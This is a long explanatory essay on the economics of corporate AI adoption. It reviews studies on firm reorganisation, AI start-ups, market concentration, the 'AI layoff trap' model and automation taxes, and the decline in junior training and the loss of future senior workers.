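The two columns also cover different groups of adopters. Companies that adopted AI before late 2018 affect only the first column, and those that adopted it from late 2022 onwards affect only the second. The results could reflect newer technology or different companies, rather than the same companies recovering from early losses. Rising interest rates and cutbacks at technology companies in the same period could also have slowed hiring.

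The study also doesn't measure reorganisation. A company that puts a chatbot on its website and one that redesigns its customer service department could both count as adopters. Rice and Guerrini cite research by Behrens and others that comes closer to measuring it. That research found that AI disrupted production and reduced productivity at first, and that productivity later improved in companies that were ready to change how they worked.

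### How many large companies have reorganised?

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, tried to separate deep use of AI from experiments with it. They had a language model score companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US firms, based on their annual reports. Scores ranged from 1 (no sign of use) to 5 (AI is central to the company's strategy and finances and embedded throughout its operations). US law forbids companies to mislead investors in these reports, which should limit exaggeration.

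In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and expected financial results from it. Most of these companies were in technology. The table shows the shares in a few industries.

| Industry | Score of 5 | Score of 4 | Score of 3 (limited use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Commercial and professional services | 14% | 21% | 43% |
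| Diversified finance | 7% | 22% | 61% |
| Retailing | 6% | 6% | 53% |
| Insurance | 0% | 9% | 61% |
| Banks | 0% | 8% | 85% |

Even these figures may overstate how many companies have reorganised. Meta scored 5 partly because AI chooses what its users see and helps advertisers find customers. A company can sell a product that depends on AI without changing its layers of staff. But a bank may have changed one department a great deal without mentioning it in its annual report.

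The profit figures only loosely resemble a J-curve. Among technology companies, the average net profit margin was 14.4% at a score of 1, 12.4% at a score of 3 and 17.4% at a score of 5. These averages mostly compare different companies, and profitable ones may have more money to spend on AI. Outside technology, too few companies scored 5 for a useful comparison.

Yu and colleagues found no significant link between a company's score and its revenue per employee. We would expect such a link if companies that reorganised around AI were already far more efficient than their rivals, unless they had passed most of the benefit to customers through lower prices.

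### Firms built around AI

New firms have no old way of working to replace. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) gives the image-generation company Midjourney, the coding-tool maker Cursor and the search company Perplexity as examples of start-ups that have grown rapidly with few staff by using AI in design, engineering and marketing. The paper suggests that generative AI makes it easier to start a business, especially a small one, by providing help with software, marketing and law that used to be expensive.

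Revenue per employee makes such firms look extraordinary, but it can be misleading when a firm buys much of its work from outside. Take two imaginary companies:

| | Start-up | Established company |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20 million | $300 million |
| Employees | 20 | 1,000 |
| Revenue per employee | $1 million | $300,000 |
| Payments to AI, cloud and other suppliers | $8 million | $50 million |
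| Contractors, as full-time workers | 40 | 0 |
| Revenue after suppliers, per worker | $200,000 | $250,000 |

The established company is more productive than the start-up once we subtract the start-up's payments to suppliers and count its contractors as workers. Without those adjustments, the start-up looks more than three times as productive. Published lists of revenue per employee rarely include supplier payments or contractor numbers.

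The most efficient companies may also be the first to adopt AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that US public companies with higher revenue per employee were more likely to later buy ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, even among companies of similar size in the same industry. An adopter's high revenue per employee may therefore date from before it bought any AI.

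Comparisons of growth rates need to account for the age of the firms. A start-up can triple its sales from $1 million to $3 million in a year, which a company with sales of $10 billion can hardly do. A fair comparison would match AI start-ups with other start-ups of the same age and industry and with similar funding.

An estimate of how AI start-ups perform would have to include the ones that failed. Suppose 100 AI start-ups each have $1 million in sales. Three years later, 70 have closed and the other 30 have $3 million each. The survivors have tripled their sales, but the group's total has fallen from $100 million to $90 million. Midjourney, Cursor and Perplexity are famous because they succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how a typical AI start-up will do.

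There are still no reliable comparisons of company survival, partly because most firms built around generative AI are only a few years old. The evidence on growth is somewhat better. In the Ramp study, small firms that spent heavily on AI grew faster, though new funding may explain it. Rice and Guerrini also cite research by Babina and others on US companies from 2010 to 2018, before generative AI. Companies that invested in AI grew faster, mainly by introducing new products, but their sales per worker did not rise. This suggests that a company can gain from AI without needing fewer people for each dollar of sales.

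### Will large companies pull further ahead?

If companies that fail to reorganise fall behind, sales should move to those that succeed. Whether this favours large or small companies depends partly on how much it costs to start using AI. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) built a model at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco to study this in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*. In the model, companies must pay a fixed integration cost before using AI, so large companies adopt it first because they can spread the cost over more sales.

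In the model, market concentration, measured by the largest companies' share of sales, first rises and then falls as AI spreads. Suppose one large company has sales of 40, six small ones have sales of 10 each, and AI raises the sales of any company that uses it by a quarter. If only the large company uses AI, its share of sales rises from 40% to about 45%. If the small companies then adopt it too, that share falls back to 40%.

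| Who uses AI | Large company's sales | Total sales | Large company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| The large company | 50 | 110 | 45% |
| The large company and three small ones | 50 | 117.5 | 43% |
| Everyone | 50 | 125 | 40% |

In the full model, cheaper AI lets large companies that already use it use more, which increases their market share. But it also leads some smaller companies to start using AI and win back customers. The first effect is stronger until about 15% of companies use AI, and the second is stronger after that. About 18% of US firms used AI last winter, so Firooz and colleagues expect further adoption to reduce concentration.

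That prediction is uncertain. It comes from a self-described incomplete draft, and in the paper's model current adoption is 15.2%, almost exactly at the turning point. Adoption could also be widespread without small firms catching up, if small firms use chatbots for emails while large firms rebuild whole departments.

Data on US industries fit the predicted change of direction. The researchers measured adoption by job advertisements that asked for AI skills. From 2010 to 2018, the leading company's share of sales rose about 8 percentage points more in industries where growth in these advertisements was one standard deviation higher. From 2019 to 2025, the difference was only 0.1 points, which could easily be due to chance. But these are correlations across fewer than 90 industries, and the second period includes the pandemic.

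Prices may not fall even if concentration does. The researchers also studied markups, which measure how far prices exceed the cost of producing one more unit. In their model, if AI spreads because it is getting cheaper, average markups keep rising because companies keep part of the saving. If it spreads because the fixed cost of adopting it is falling, markups rise and then fall. In the data, markups rose more in industries where AI spread faster, in both periods. Higher markups weaken the price pressure on companies that haven't adopted AI.

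The model can't show whether those companies will survive, because it assumes a fixed number of companies selling ordinary goods and services. It also leaves out the transition, including the J-curve. A small company might benefit from AI in the long run but run out of money while reorganising.

### Is reorganisation forced on companies yet?

Most companies don't yet seem to have to reorganise around AI to survive. About four fifths of the S&P 500 scored 3 or lower in 2025, and high-scoring companies did not have clearly higher revenue per employee. Many low-scoring companies may be right to wait. Yu and colleagues cite work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that gradual adoption can be best when a new technology might cause serious damage, because it gives people time to learn about the risks. This could apply to a bank that fears giving thousands of customers wrong information.

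Software companies are probably under the most pressure to reorganise. They use AI most deeply, their product is digital, and rivals can copy a new feature quickly. So far, this argument rests on the nature of the industry. It would be stronger with evidence that software companies had lost customers to similar rivals that had access to the same AI but had reorganised. Professional services and finance could come next, although licences, regulation and long client relationships give established firms more time.

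The pressure to reorganise could grow quickly if new firms learn to do the same work at much lower cost. Established companies would then face the same problem as the manufacturers, replacing a system that still works, while new rivals could start with the better one. This would also change who loses their jobs first. A company that reorganises gradually can stop hiring juniors and keep its experienced staff for years, but if it loses its customers to a new rival and closes, juniors, managers and executives lose their jobs at the same time.

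## Can job cuts that pay for one company harm companies as a group?

A company that replaces staff with AI keeps all the wages it saves, but other companies bear some of the cost because its former employees have less to spend on what those companies sell. If it also stops training juniors, its whole industry will have fewer experienced people to hire ten years later. If every company does the same, all of them could end up worse off than if they had cut fewer jobs.

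### The layoff trap

Economists call the first of these losses a demand externality, meaning the sales that other firms lose when one firm's laid-off workers spend less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model it in an industry of identical competing firms. Each firm starts with one worker per task and chooses what share of its tasks to give to AI. The model uses these quantities:

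- N is the number of firms.
- w is the wage for a task, and c is the cost of having AI do it.
- s = w − c is the firm's saving on each task it automates.
- λ is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products.
- η is the share of lost wages that displaced workers recover through new jobs or benefits.
- ℓ = λ(1 − η)w is the spending the industry loses for each automated task.
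- k measures how quickly integration costs rise as a firm automates more of its tasks.

A firm starts with the easiest tasks. It keeps going until the saving on one more task no longer covers the cost of integrating it and the firm's own share of the lost sales. The firms divide the industry's sales equally, so each loses only ℓ/N in sales for every task it automates. If they decided together, they would count all of ℓ:

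share each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

share that maximises joint profit = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

Both shares must be between 0 and 1. Suppose the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost wages. Then s is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × 1, or 0.35. With seven firms and k at 1, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, but their joint profit would be highest if each automated 35%.

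A firm's average gain per task, compared with an industry that uses no AI, is:

gain = s × own share − ℓ × average share − (k ÷ 2) × own share²

At 65% automation, the gain is about 1.6% of a worker's wage, compared with about 6.1% at 35%. The firms still benefit from AI, but they miss nearly three quarters of the possible profit. Workers lose far more. Their total income, including what displaced workers recover, falls to 54.5% of its original level, when it could have been 75.5%.

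The table shows why no firm holds back from cutting jobs. It gives one firm's gain per task, depending on what that firm and the other six do.

| | The other six automate 35% | The other six automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | 0.061 | −0.029 |
| This firm automates 65% | 0.106 | 0.016 |

The firm gains 0.045 by automating 65% of its tasks instead of 35%, whatever its rivals do. An agreement to stop at 35% would break down unless someone could enforce it, because every firm would profit from cheating.

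The firm would automate 65% of its tasks even if it knew that its rivals would automate none. The trap therefore does not depend on firms copying one another, unlike the strategic complementarity that economists have tested for in Europe.

### Why more competitors widen the gap

A monopoly would lose every sale that its own layoffs destroyed, so it would stop at 35%. The more firms there are, the smaller each one's share of the lost sales.

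| Number of firms | Share automated | Gain per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.061 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 0.046 |
| 7 | 65% | 0.016 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 |

With very many firms, competition eliminates the whole gain from AI. Firms can even end up worse off than before AI existed. If AI cost 0.8, each automated task would save 0.2 but cost the industry 0.35 in sales, so firms as a group would do best not to automate. Seven firms would still automate 15% of their tasks, and each would lose about 0.034 per task.

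More capable AI does not solve the problem. If AI produces more per task than a worker does, each firm expects to take customers from its rivals by automating faster. All the firms reason the same way, so they all automate more than before and none gains customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

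The gap closes if integration becomes cheap enough. In the example, once k falls to 0.35, automating every task maximises joint profit, and firms do so. Workers then have only the 30% of their old income that they recover elsewhere.

### A tax on automation or a basic income

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that the firm's decision costs its rivals:

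tax = ℓ × (1 − 1/N)

In the example, the tax is 0.35 × 6/7, or 0.3, which is 30% of the replaced worker's wage. The tax lowers the saving on each task from 0.7 to 0.4, and firms choose to automate 35% of their tasks. The table applies the paper's formulas for other policies to the same example.

| Policy | Share firms automate | Share that maximises joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
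| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Firms give all their profits to workers | 61% | 35% |
| Four of the seven firms decide together | 50% at those four, 65% elsewhere | 35% |
| Retraining raises recovered wages from 30% to 65% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| Tax of 0.3 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, employed or not. In the model it raises every firm's sales by a fixed amount, so it doesn't change what a firm gains by automating one more task. A tax on profits doesn't affect automation either, because a firm that keeps 70% of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible. Retraining narrows the gap by making layoffs less harmful, although firms then automate slightly more.

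The government could spend the tax revenue on retraining, which would reduce the tax it needs to charge later. But it would have to find out how much each firm had automated, and a country that imposed the tax alone might drive the automated work abroad. In an economy where AI does nearly all the work, the tax would have no excess automation to prevent, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would instead tax profits to pay for a basic income.

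Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, accepts that the trap is real but objects that the paper's conclusion about basic income follows from how the paper defines it. If the payment is a constant that can't affect anyone's behaviour, it can't affect automation. Santens argues that a guaranteed income would let laid-off workers retrain, start businesses or wait for a better job, all of which would raise η.

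The paper warns that its result should not be read as a judgement on every form of basic income. Whether the payments would raise η is an empirical question, because some people might take longer to return to work. Santens cites research on Alaska, which has paid all its residents a dividend since 1982, that found no effect on overall employment and a small rise in part-time work. This suggests that the dividend did not make people much less willing to work, but it doesn't show whether laid-off workers would get back to their old pay sooner.

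Santens also disputes the comparison with pollution, arguing that automation is usually good and destroys sales only because people depend on jobs for their income. Santens would therefore tax automation to share the gains, without trying to slow it down. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend something similar for the later stage, so the two sides differ mainly over the transition.

### Does the lost spending come back?

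The size of the gap depends heavily on λ. In the example, workers spend half their income on the products of seven firms, a share that few real industries could match. If they spent 2% instead, ℓ would be 0.014, and firms would automate 69.8% of their tasks when 68.6% would be best for them jointly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in all the others, so a model of one industry understates the harm. This is reasonable, but in a whole economy the money workers lose can also return to companies in more ways.

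Some of the money that firms save by cutting jobs goes to their owners. In the main version of the model, owners spend none of it on the industry's products. If they spent half their profits on those products, firms in the example would automate 61% of their tasks instead of 65%, and the best level for the firms as a group would still be 35%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think owners' spending has a smaller effect in reality, because rich people save most of their extra income or spend it on luxuries, which a supermarket chain can't quickly start selling.

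New jobs could restore more of the lost spending. If displaced workers recovered all their lost wages, companies would no longer automate too much. If they moved into better-paid work, companies would automate too little, because each would ignore the extra sales its rivals gained. Fortune (2026) reports that David George of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz calls the idea of an AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy", although his firm makes its money from technology companies. Many US workers displaced in past layoffs, however, have had to accept lower pay in their next job.

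Falling wages would also weaken the incentive to automate. If the wage in the example dropped from 1 to 0.8, firms would automate 46% of their tasks, while the joint optimum would be 22%. The gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 24, but the people still working would earn a fifth less.

The model also leaves out a benefit to customers. AI produces as much as the workers it replaces, so when spending falls, output stays the same and prices drop. Anyone whose income has held up can then buy more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add up profits and wages without adjusting for the lower prices, so they miss this gain, as they acknowledge for the case where AI raises output. Part of the apparent loss to everyone may therefore be a transfer from firms and displaced workers to other customers.

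The most serious objection to the argument is that lower interest rates could make up for the lost spending. If automation moves income from workers to owners who save more of it, savings grow and interest rates should fall. Cheaper borrowing then encourages companies to build and households to buy, until total spending is back where it was. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that there would be no case for their tax if this adjustment worked smoothly, but argue that it can fail when rates are already close to zero or when people who have lost their jobs can't borrow against future earnings.

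### A slump or a boom

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) studies this problem in a model of the whole economy. In the model, workers spend everything they earn, while capital owners save part of their income. AI increases the share of tasks that machines can do, and workers' share of national income falls by the same amount.

Suppose workers receive 60 of every 100 dollars of income and spend all of it, while owners spend half of what they receive. If AI moves 5 dollars from workers to owners, consumption falls by 2.50. Companies that expect weaker sales then also invest less. Unless the central bank responds, output can fall even though AI lets the economy produce more.

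The same advance in AI produces a boom if the central bank keeps the economy at full employment. Companies first invest heavily in the new technology. Later, workers also consume more, because total income grows enough to outweigh their smaller share of it. Automation therefore does not inevitably lead companies to lose customers, and Fornaro and Wolf stress that they are not predicting a slump.

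The central bank may have trouble achieving this. At first, companies need less labour, so wages have to fall relative to prices to keep everyone in work. Employers rarely cut pay in dollar terms, so prices have to rise instead, and the bank has to accept either more inflation or more unemployment. In later years, workers may spend so little that the bank would need to set interest rates below zero, which it can't do.

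Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which lowers companies' costs and supports workers' incomes. In the layoff-trap model, paying firms 0.3 for each task a person still does would reduce automation as much as taxing each automated task by 0.3, but the government would have to fund the subsidy, whereas the tax would raise revenue.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see early signs of strain in US data for the beginning of 2026, when business investment overtook consumer spending as the main source of growth. But Fornaro and Wolf expect investment to lead growth early in an AI boom, so the figures fit both accounts. Layoffs that companies attribute to AI have also been too small a share of US layoffs to affect total spending much.

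Block's higher profits after its layoffs don't show whether job cuts harm companies as a group either, because in the model a firm that automates before its rivals does very well. Falling profits across an industry where most companies were laying people off would be better evidence of the trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for this pattern in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, but they concede that it would require far more layoffs than have happened so far.

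### Who pays for training?

The economist Gary Becker argued that companies won't pay to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, since rivals can hire the people they have trained. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that employers get round this by having juniors do work that earns money while they learn. Lawyers, for example, learn to advise clients partly by spending years reviewing contracts, and a law firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to do this work.

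AI threatens this arrangement by doing the same work more cheaply. Suppose a junior costs $100,000 a year in pay and supervision and does routine work worth $100,000, so two years of training cost the employer nothing. If AI halves the value of that work, the employer loses $50,000 a year, or $100,000 over the two years. It could try to recover that loss by paying the employee less than the market salary after training, but a rival that had spent nothing on training could offer the full salary.

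Trained workers are a kind of shared resource for employers. Each company wants plenty of them in its industry but would rather someone else paid to train them.

### When an apprenticeship still pays

Luis Garicano, who devised the model of knowledge hierarchies, has studied with Luis Rayo whether AI will make training unprofitable. In their earlier work on apprenticeships, they assumed that the apprentice can't afford the training and can't make a binding promise to pay for it later (Kellogg Insight, 2026). The expert therefore has a reason to stretch out the training to get more cheap work from the apprentice.

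AI has two opposing effects on this bargain, which Rayo calls "a race between the two". It reduces the value of a beginner's work, but it may also make a fully trained expert more productive, which gives both sides more to gain from the training.

Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, measure the outcome with what they call the expertise leverage ratio:

ratio = output of a fully trained person ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

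According to *Training in the Age of AI*, if the ratio is above e (about 2.72), careers are certain to be at least as profitable as they were before AI. Below e, experts have less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could make the career unviable.

For example, if a trained lawyer produces work worth $300,000 a year and a novice who barely beats AI produces $100,000, the ratio is 3 and training is safe. If AI improves and a novice must produce $150,000 to beat it, the ratio drops to 2. It returns to 3 if AI also raises the trained lawyer's output to $450,000. Training should therefore continue in occupations where AI makes experts much more productive, even if AI does most of the beginners' work.

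The model in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) does not include harm to other companies, however. In the model, training continues for as long as the expert and the novice, taken together, gain from it.

### When the best teachers take fewer juniors

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) describes how experts can automate too much. Each expert needs several novices to do routine tasks, and novices pick up the skill of the expert they work for, so they accept low pay to work for the best ones. But their pay can't fall below zero, and banks won't lend against know-how because they can't repossess it.

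Suppose a leading investment banker would earn $500,000 from a deal if an unpaid junior did the routine work, and $550,000 if AI did it, after paying for the software. The job would have raised the junior's future earnings by $200,000. If the junior could pay the banker some of that money in advance, both would be better off keeping the job. The junior can't, so the banker uses AI and gains $50,000, while the junior loses $200,000 in future earnings.

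In Ide's main scenario, the displaced juniors still find work, but with less skilled experts, so they learn less and later become weaker teachers. Output jumps when AI arrives, then grows more slowly. With Ide's illustrative values, output is at first 68% higher than it would have been without the new automation. That advantage is gone by the third career stage after that, and by the fourth, output is 16% lower than it would have been.

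Those values are not estimates, but Ide also made a rough calculation for the United States. It assumes that people spend 20 years as novices and 20 as experts, and that 65% of economic growth comes from passing on tacit knowledge. Automating 5% of entry-level tasks would then reduce annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% would reduce it by about 0.35 points.

| | 5% of entry-level tasks | 30% of entry-level tasks |
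|---|---|---|
| One-off gain from AI | 0.71% | 7% |
| Time until slower growth cancels the gain | Under 15 years | Under 20 years |
| Output in 2100, compared with no AI | 2.72% lower | 14.15% lower |

Ide says this is not a forecast, and it leaves out any new discoveries that AI makes possible. Even if companies created new junior jobs after 20 years and growth recovered as a result, the knowledge lost in the meantime would cancel the one-off gain.

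The result could also reverse if AI lets the best experts take on so many more projects that they hire more juniors in total, even with fewer on each project. New kinds of junior work would have a similar effect. Ide cites reports that US graduates are joining smaller and less prestigious firms than before. This fits the model, but no one has yet measured whether AI is the reason or whether these graduates learn less.

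There is better evidence that juniors learn from being near senior colleagues. Ide describes a study by Emanuel and others of a large US company, where younger engineers who sat near experienced ones received more feedback and later wrote better code. Other employers were also more likely to hire them away, a risk that discourages companies from training people.

### Losses that fall on workers

In a model by Afrouzi and colleagues, published as a University of Chicago working paper, people learn faster when there are more tasks for workers to do, and later become managers who create new tasks. Their skills are useful throughout the industry. Each company is too small to affect how fast people learn, so it ignores learning when it decides to automate. No single worker could offer a pay cut large enough to change that decision.

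If people learn a lot on the job and there is plenty of room to create new tasks, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In one, companies automate little, people learn quickly, and skilled managers keep creating work for beginners. In the other, companies automate most or all entry-level work, and few people learn the skills to manage. Cheaper AI improves the first state by helping managers create tasks, but makes the second worse. If people learn little on the job, only one state is possible.

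Companies earn roughly the same profits in both states. When they automate more, they save on wages but have fewer new products to sell. Nearly all the loss therefore falls on workers, and employers in this model have little reason to demand a solution, even as a group.

Afrouzi and colleagues would tax the profits that companies make by automating existing tasks and subsidise their spending on new tasks at the same rate. A tax on all AI could backfire by making it more expensive for managers to create work. Afrouzi and colleagues don't estimate the right rate or provide data on which outcome the United States is heading for.

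The number of trained people can fall without a market failure. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) assumes that everyone can borrow freely and that employers pay people exactly what their work is worth. In this model, automating junior tasks can still reduce long-run output if it saves only a little money, because automation lowers pay early in a career and raises it later.

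Suppose a career pays $40,000 a year at junior level and $60,000 at senior level. With one plausible set of values in the model, AI that does junior work for 5% less lowers junior pay to $38,000 and raises senior pay to about $62,100. Total pay hardly changes. But people value money more when they get it sooner, so some choose jobs that need no experience instead, and the economy has fewer senior workers as a result.

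Workers who are already senior gain, because their pay rises and they earned the old wage when they were junior. Any policy that prevented the fall in output would therefore hurt someone. Asriyan and colleagues found a similar pattern with industrial robots in the United States. In industries where robots mainly took over junior tasks, employment fell more, the workforce grew older, and the pay gap between older and younger workers widened. They also calculate that robots saved enough money to raise total output despite these effects, so a fall in output depends on automation being only slightly cheaper than people.

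### Will companies notice the shortage in time?

A shortage of seniors might correct itself. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models companies that know juniors later become seniors. When AI raises productivity, these companies freeze junior hiring, but resume it once their seniors start to leave.

Suppose an industry has 100 seniors who each do two units of work and 200 juniors who each do one, for a total of 400 units. Every year 10 seniors leave, and one junior in 20 becomes a senior. AI then doubles the work each senior can do, and the industry still needs 400 units.

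| | Seniors | Juniors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 200 |
| When AI arrives | 100 | 0 |
| One year later | 90 | 40 |
| Two years later | 83 | 68 |
| In the long run | 67 | 133 |

The industry ends up smaller, but it again has two juniors for every senior. That ratio changes permanently only if AI helps juniors learn faster, because then fewer juniors can supply enough seniors. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. Customer-support agents seemed to learn from their AI assistant, but Afrouzi and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people who used AI learned less.

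Recovery would come too late for some people. Friebel and colleagues describe a "lost cohort" that looks for work during the freeze and misses the chance to gain experience, while those who come later benefit from the shortage of senior workers. Companies also lose value if their senior workers need knowledge of that particular business, because outsiders can't replace them.

Drago answers that executives who expect AI to do senior work soon won't care about losing future managers. Whether this makes sense depends on how confident they are. Suppose training a junior costs $50,000, and having a qualified senior ten years later is worth $200,000 if AI still can't do the job. If executives see a 60% chance that AI will be able to do it, the training has an expected value of $80,000 and is worth paying for.

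If half of all trainees leave for rivals, however, the company can expect to keep only $40,000 of that value, so it stops training. The industry would still have gained from the training, because the trainees who leave use their skills at other companies. If the chance of automation were 80%, the expected value would fall to $40,000 even if nobody left, and Drago's executives would be right to stop training. An industry could therefore run short of senior workers even if most of its executives thought Drago was only probably right.

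Some executives reject Drago's reasoning. Friebel and colleagues report that Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud computing business, called replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard" because after ten years nobody would have learned anything. Garman was stating an intention, not describing Amazon's hiring record. The small US firms that spent heavily on AI did increase their entry-level staff, although new funding may explain the increase.

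Ide mentions two more studies that find gains for some young workers. Johnston and Makridis found that younger workers' employment and wages rose as AI spread, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the study's data are not detailed enough. In Brazil, de Souza found that AI seems to displace younger workers in administrative jobs but help those in production. None of these studies follows juniors long enough to show whether they become the seniors that employers will need.
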